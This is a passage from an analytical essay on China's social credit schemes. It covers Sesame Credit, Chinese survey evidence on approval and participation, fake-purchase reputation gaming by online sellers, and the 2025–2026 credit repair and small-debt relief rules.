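Volunteering for points is hard to classify as gaming or improvement. If the score exists to get more people to volunteer, someone who puts in 10 hours has served that purpose. But those hours may mislead other residents if they read the score as a sign of goodwill, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

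Sesame Credit, which outsiders often confuse with the government's schemes, is a private product that Alibaba's finance affiliate launched in 2015. Users who opt in get a score between 350 and 950, and a high score lets them rent a bicycle, for example, without paying a deposit. The company said it considered users' contacts, which raises Tirole's concern about guilt by association. The central bank never licensed Sesame Credit as a separate credit bureau, but in 2018 it licensed a joint venture that included Sesame Credit and several rivals.

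A bicycle rental company that waives the deposit for customers with good scores shows confidence in the scores. It does not need to trust the customers themselves, because anyone who keeps a bicycle risks losing their good score.

Gaming is easier to document in Chinese online shopping than in the local schemes. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Haitao Xu and others (2015) found more than 11,000 sellers ordering fake purchases on five underground markets within two months. A shop using these services could build its reputation at least ten times as fast as an honest shop.

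### Approval and participation in China

Genia Kostka of the Freie Universität Berlin published the first survey of Chinese opinion on social credit in 2019, according to MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020). Of the 2,209 internet users in the survey, 80 percent approved of such systems. More than 80 percent used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, but only 7 percent knew they were part of a local government one. Most respondents therefore can't have based their approval on experience with a government score they knew they had.

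The survey offers more evidence about trust in the score-keeper than about trust between people. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that respondents trusted the state more than private companies to handle personal data. Fewer than 2 percent thought companies should run a nationwide system. Approval was highest among wealthy, educated and urban respondents, who may have had the most to gain from rewards such as discounts on rented bicycles and faster airport check-in.

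Approval of social credit may come from distrust of other people. Steinhardt and Göbel (2026) studied Chinese social media in *Protecting society from itself* and found that the state had some success in presenting social credit as protection against a society without norms. People who accept that argument want scores because they expect strangers to behave badly.

Support for social credit also depends on what people know about it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Kostka (2022) reports a field experiment with 750 college students, whose support fell significantly when they learned how the state could use the system for repression. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) showed 1,600 people in China different descriptions of the system. A description like those in Western media reduced support only when it said that the system monitored social behavior.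 Some respondents may hide criticism from researchers, so surveys probably overstate approval.

High approval has not led to high participation (Li and Kostka, *Accepting but not Engaging with it*, 2022). The schemes collect data on everyone, but people choose whether to use them actively (Loefflad, *Automated Decision-Making Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, 2024). In preliminary results from several cities, people who used a local scheme complied with rules more and were more engaged, but people who were already public-spirited may have been more likely to join.

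Loefflad also found that local schemes seemed to raise the lowest levels of helpful behavior in a city but limit the highest. Rewards may have weakened some people's own motives to help. Users judged the schemes' legitimacy mainly by whether the schemes worked and whether they themselves had done well. These findings are evidence of compliance and some confidence in the schemes, but Loefflad did not report whether users trusted one another more.

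### Credit repair

People with bad records need a way to show they have changed, and low scorers in the Munich experiment often lacked one. China has an official procedure for removing bad records, called credit repair, and changed the rules for it in 2025 and 2026.

*China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025), from China's State Council, describes a plan to disclose all public records of dishonest conduct on one website, Credit China, which would also accept all applications for credit repair. The plan also calls for better classification of dishonest conduct. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains that a company can apply to have a negative record removed. New rules for these applications took effect on April 1, 2026.

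Personal debts are recorded in the central bank's separate database. Caixin's *China to Clear Small Overdue Personal Debts From Credit Records* (2025) reported that on December 22, 2025, the bank announced one-off relief for people who had fallen behind between January 2020 and the end of 2025. If they repaid an overdue amount of up to 10,000 yuan ($1,420) in full by March 31, 2026, it would no longer appear on their credit reports. The People's Bank of China applies the limit to each overdue amount, according to its answers to common questions. Someone with three overdue debts of 8,000 yuan could therefore apparently clear them all, while someone with a single debt of 12,000 yuan could not.

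Borrowers had to repay to qualify, so the relief rewarded a real change, but it also hid accurate information. Suppose 9,000 borrowers have never paid late and default on their next loan 2 percent of the time, while 1,000 have repaid a late debt and default 8 percent of the time. If lenders can no longer tell them apart, they see a single group that defaults 2.6 percent of the time, and borrowers who always paid on time may face slightly higher interest.

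The short deadline limited gaming, because anyone who had not yet missed a payment had only nine days after the announcement to miss one and still qualify. If the central bank offered the same relief every year, borrowers would learn that they could miss small payments and erase the record later.

Officials said the policy did not relax credit discipline, according to China Daily. The Standard's *China to scrub small overdue debts from credit records* linked it to the government's wish to revive household borrowing. A lender who approves someone with a repaired record may not know that an overdue debt was removed, so the approval can't show that the lender has forgiven the borrower.

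Researchers could test whether people with repaired records deserved the second chance by comparing borrowers who repaid debts just under 10,000 yuan with those who repaid debts just over that amount. The two groups should be similar except that only the first had its records cleared. The central bank's database would show which group got new loans more easily and whether each group repaid them.
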